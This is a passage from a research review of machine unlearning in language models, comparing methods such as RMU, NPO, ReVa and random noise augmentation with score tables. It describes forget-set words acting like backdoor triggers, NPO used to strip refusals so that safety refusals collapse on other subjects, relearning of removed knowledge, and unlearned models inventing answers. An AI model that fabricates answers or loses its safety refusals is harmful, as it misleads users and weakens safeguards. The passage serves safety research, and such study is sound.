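| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |

Gu and colleagues' remedy, ReVa, uses RMU's forget loss but replaces the random direction with one taken from the model's internal activity when it declines to answer. ReVa made refusals more stable than "I don't know" training did, and took about 6 minutes instead of 211. But it did not make the model choose "I don't know" more often on multiple-choice questions, and they did not study in depth whether further training would undo it.

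Models trained with NPO and similar methods avoided the first four answer positions, so they often chose the fifth option whatever it said. This made the methods seem to do much better when the fifth option was "I don't know", but the models also chose that option when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated sentence about the weather in California. With the options in random order, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2 percent of the time, about as often as chance.

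Gu and colleagues count any answer the model invents in place of forgotten knowledge as dishonest. That standard conflicts with the aim of matching a model retrained without the target data, which may also guess when it does not know. So invented answers about viruses are not always a side effect of unlearning, but they can still mislead people who rely on them.

It is hard to judge from single examples how an unlearned model should behave. In one TOFU example from *Confess What You Know* (2026), an unlearned model replaced an author's forgotten LGBTQ+ identity with "identifies as a female", while the gold-standard model answered the same question with meaningless repetition. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a trade-off that earlier researchers identified, in which aggressive unlearning damages general ability and cautious unlearning leaves a fluent model that fills the gaps with new fabrications.

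### A forgotten word in a harmless question

A word from the forget set can also make an unlearned model get unrelated questions wrong. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in WMDP's forget set. This should not make a question about law or history harder. The original Zephyr-7B scored slightly higher after the change, but the unlearned models scored much lower. A retrained model should not have this weakness, even if it had seldom seen the term.

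Unlearning trains the model to respond to certain words with disrupted internal activity, even when those words appear in a harmless question. Dang and colleagues compare this effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.

Their remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), adds small random changes to the original model's internal activity on retained text and trains the unlearned model to match the result. This makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances. In the table, arrows show how the scores changed when the researchers added RNA to each method. The WMDP score is the average for biology and cybersecurity, and a lower score means more forgetting.

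| Method | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 → 29.8 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 52.3 |
| NPO + KL | 27.2 → 27.7 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 29.4 → 48.0 |
| SimNPO + KL | 26.8 → 27.6 | 55.9 → 55.6 | 33.3 → 41.9 |
| DPO + KL | 27.1 → 28.2 | 53.7 → 54.5 | 40.8 → 47.1 |

RNA repaired part of the damage but made forgetting slightly less effective. Models trained with it also relearned the forgotten material faster, which matters if the developer publishes the weights. Too much noise lowered accuracy again.

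The theory behind RNA is less encouraging than the experiments. If the forgotten word disturbs the internal activity with variance η and RNA adds noise with variance ν, the probability that the word does not raise the model's loss is approximately

½ − (1/π) · arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + *G*)]

where *G* compares the loss's sensitivity with and without the word. With *G* = 1 and equal variances, the probability is 0.35. Making ν four times as large as η raises it only to 0.42, and it can never exceed one half.

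A high robustness score can be misleading. Adding ordinary dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to one version of NPO raised accuracy on the altered questions from 43.2 to 58.7 percent. But the model also scored 51.9 percent on WMDP, so it had forgotten hardly any of the hazardous knowledge it was meant to unlearn.

### Weaker reasoning

The evidence that unlearning weakens reasoning is less dramatic. In Dang and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B's score on the everyday reasoning test CommonsenseQA was 66.1 percent before unlearning, 65.3 after RMU, 64.1 after NPO with a KL term and 56.7 after one version of DPO. On ARC's harder science questions, it scored 57.0 percent before unlearning and 56.3, 56.7 and 54.1 after the same three methods, in that order.

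Ko and colleagues found larger drops in performance with some methods. Gradient ascent with a KL term lowered accuracy on ARC's easier questions from 79.9 to 72.5 percent, and LLMU lowered it to 69.2 percent, but RMU hardly changed it. On MT-Bench, which scores written answers from 1 to 10, LLMU lowered the average from 6.7 to 5.1.

The loss therefore depends on the method, and results from models trained on filtered text suggest that it is avoidable. However, these tests do not isolate reasoning, because a wrong answer to a science question may reflect a missing fact. Most are also multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence about damage to long chains of reasoning.

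### Misconduct on other subjects

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove refusals instead of knowledge. A developer might want this for a medical chatbot that has to give advice a general chatbot would refuse to give. The researchers used the model's own refusals on one subject as the forget set, then tested whether it still refused on others.

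The table shows refusal rates when the target was "safety", one of seven categories of harmful or sensitive request. The last figure in each cell comes from a separate run that added refusals on other subjects and ordinary instructions as retain data.

| Subject | Mistral-7B: before / after / with retain data (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: before / after / with retain data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 / 36.6 / 40.9 | 98.0 / 18.3 / 16.1 |
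| Cybersecurity | 67.0 / 10.0 / 69.5 | 93.0 / 13.0 / 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 / 39.5 / 56.5 | 100 / 62.0 / 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 / 96.5 / 94.0 | 100 / 71.0 / 83.0 |

MMLU scores fell by about one point or less without retain data, so a general test would not have revealed the problem. The damage spread less when cybersecurity was the target, with Mistral's refusal rate on safety falling from 94 to 64 percent and Qwen's from 98 to 91.

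Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but the result is closer to a loss of safety training, because their tests measured whether the models refused, not whether they volunteered harmful content. The unlearning targeted refusal itself, so the result also does not show that removing knowledge of viruses would cause misconduct.

Shared internal features may explain why unlearning damages more than its target. In Mistral, the internal direction for safety overlapped with the directions for all the other subjects, and the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the one for safety. These overlaps match the pattern of lost refusals, but two targets are too few to establish that they caused it.

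### How the model first learned the facts

The wording and arrangement of the original training text affect how cleanly a developer can remove a fact. To study this, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same facts about invented people, presented in different ways. They then removed some of the facts with GA or with task vectors. The second method trains a copy of the model, with weights θ_overfit, until it has memorised the forget set, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

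θ(new) = θ − α · (θ_overfit − θ)

The researchers varied the number of gradient ascent steps or the size of α and compared whole curves of forgetting against retention, so the result did not depend on one stopping point.

Facts were harder to remove when the model had learned them in three wordings and the retained facts in only one. Removal was easier when only the retained facts had several wordings. When both sets of facts did, unlearning worked better than when every fact had a single wording. One possible reason is that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way.

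Facts were considerably harder to remove when a passage mixed them with facts the model should keep than when the whole passage belonged to the forget set or each fact had its own sentence. A paragraph that describes both a dangerous experiment and ordinary immunology would therefore be an especially difficult target.

Developers could apply these results by paraphrasing training text and separating material they may later have to remove. They would need more text and some idea of what they will be asked to remove. Wu and colleagues tested only facts added by fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

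### Wider retain data and narrower targets

Training a model on its knowledge holes can repair them, but it can also undo some of the unlearning. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the questions they had found, and afterwards none of its answers to the adjacent questions scored 1. Harmful answers returned in 10 percent of cases with ordinary training, and in 90 percent with a KL term that pulled the model towards its original predictions. A new search also found more holes.

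The researchers then added the questions to the retain set and repeated unlearning from the original model, stopping when no answers were harmful. The share of adjacent answers scoring 1 started at 38.5 percent and was 8.1, 65.2 and 27.6 percent over the three rounds. In every round, at least 87 percent of answers to newly found latent questions scored 1.

The researchers kept the retain set at 817 examples, so the new questions replaced 700 of the original ones and this was not quite a test of a wider set. A larger set might have worked better, though recovery was also incomplete when Mushtaq and colleagues added data. In Mistral, the added data restored refusals on cybersecurity but not on bias, and left slightly more refusals on the target.

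Developers can instead narrow the target to particular words or passages. Zhou and colleagues found that applying NPO only to unwanted words was not enough to protect other knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) proposes a more selective method, which compares a model's answers with trusted evidence, marks the unsupported passages, traces them to a small set of internal pathways and edits only those pathways.

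This could help remove false beliefs about viruses, but dangerous virology is often accurate, so the developer would still need a separate rule or record of sources to decide which true statements to remove. The model may also store the same knowledge in other pathways, so an edit small enough to spare ordinary biology could leave some of the dangerous knowledge in place.
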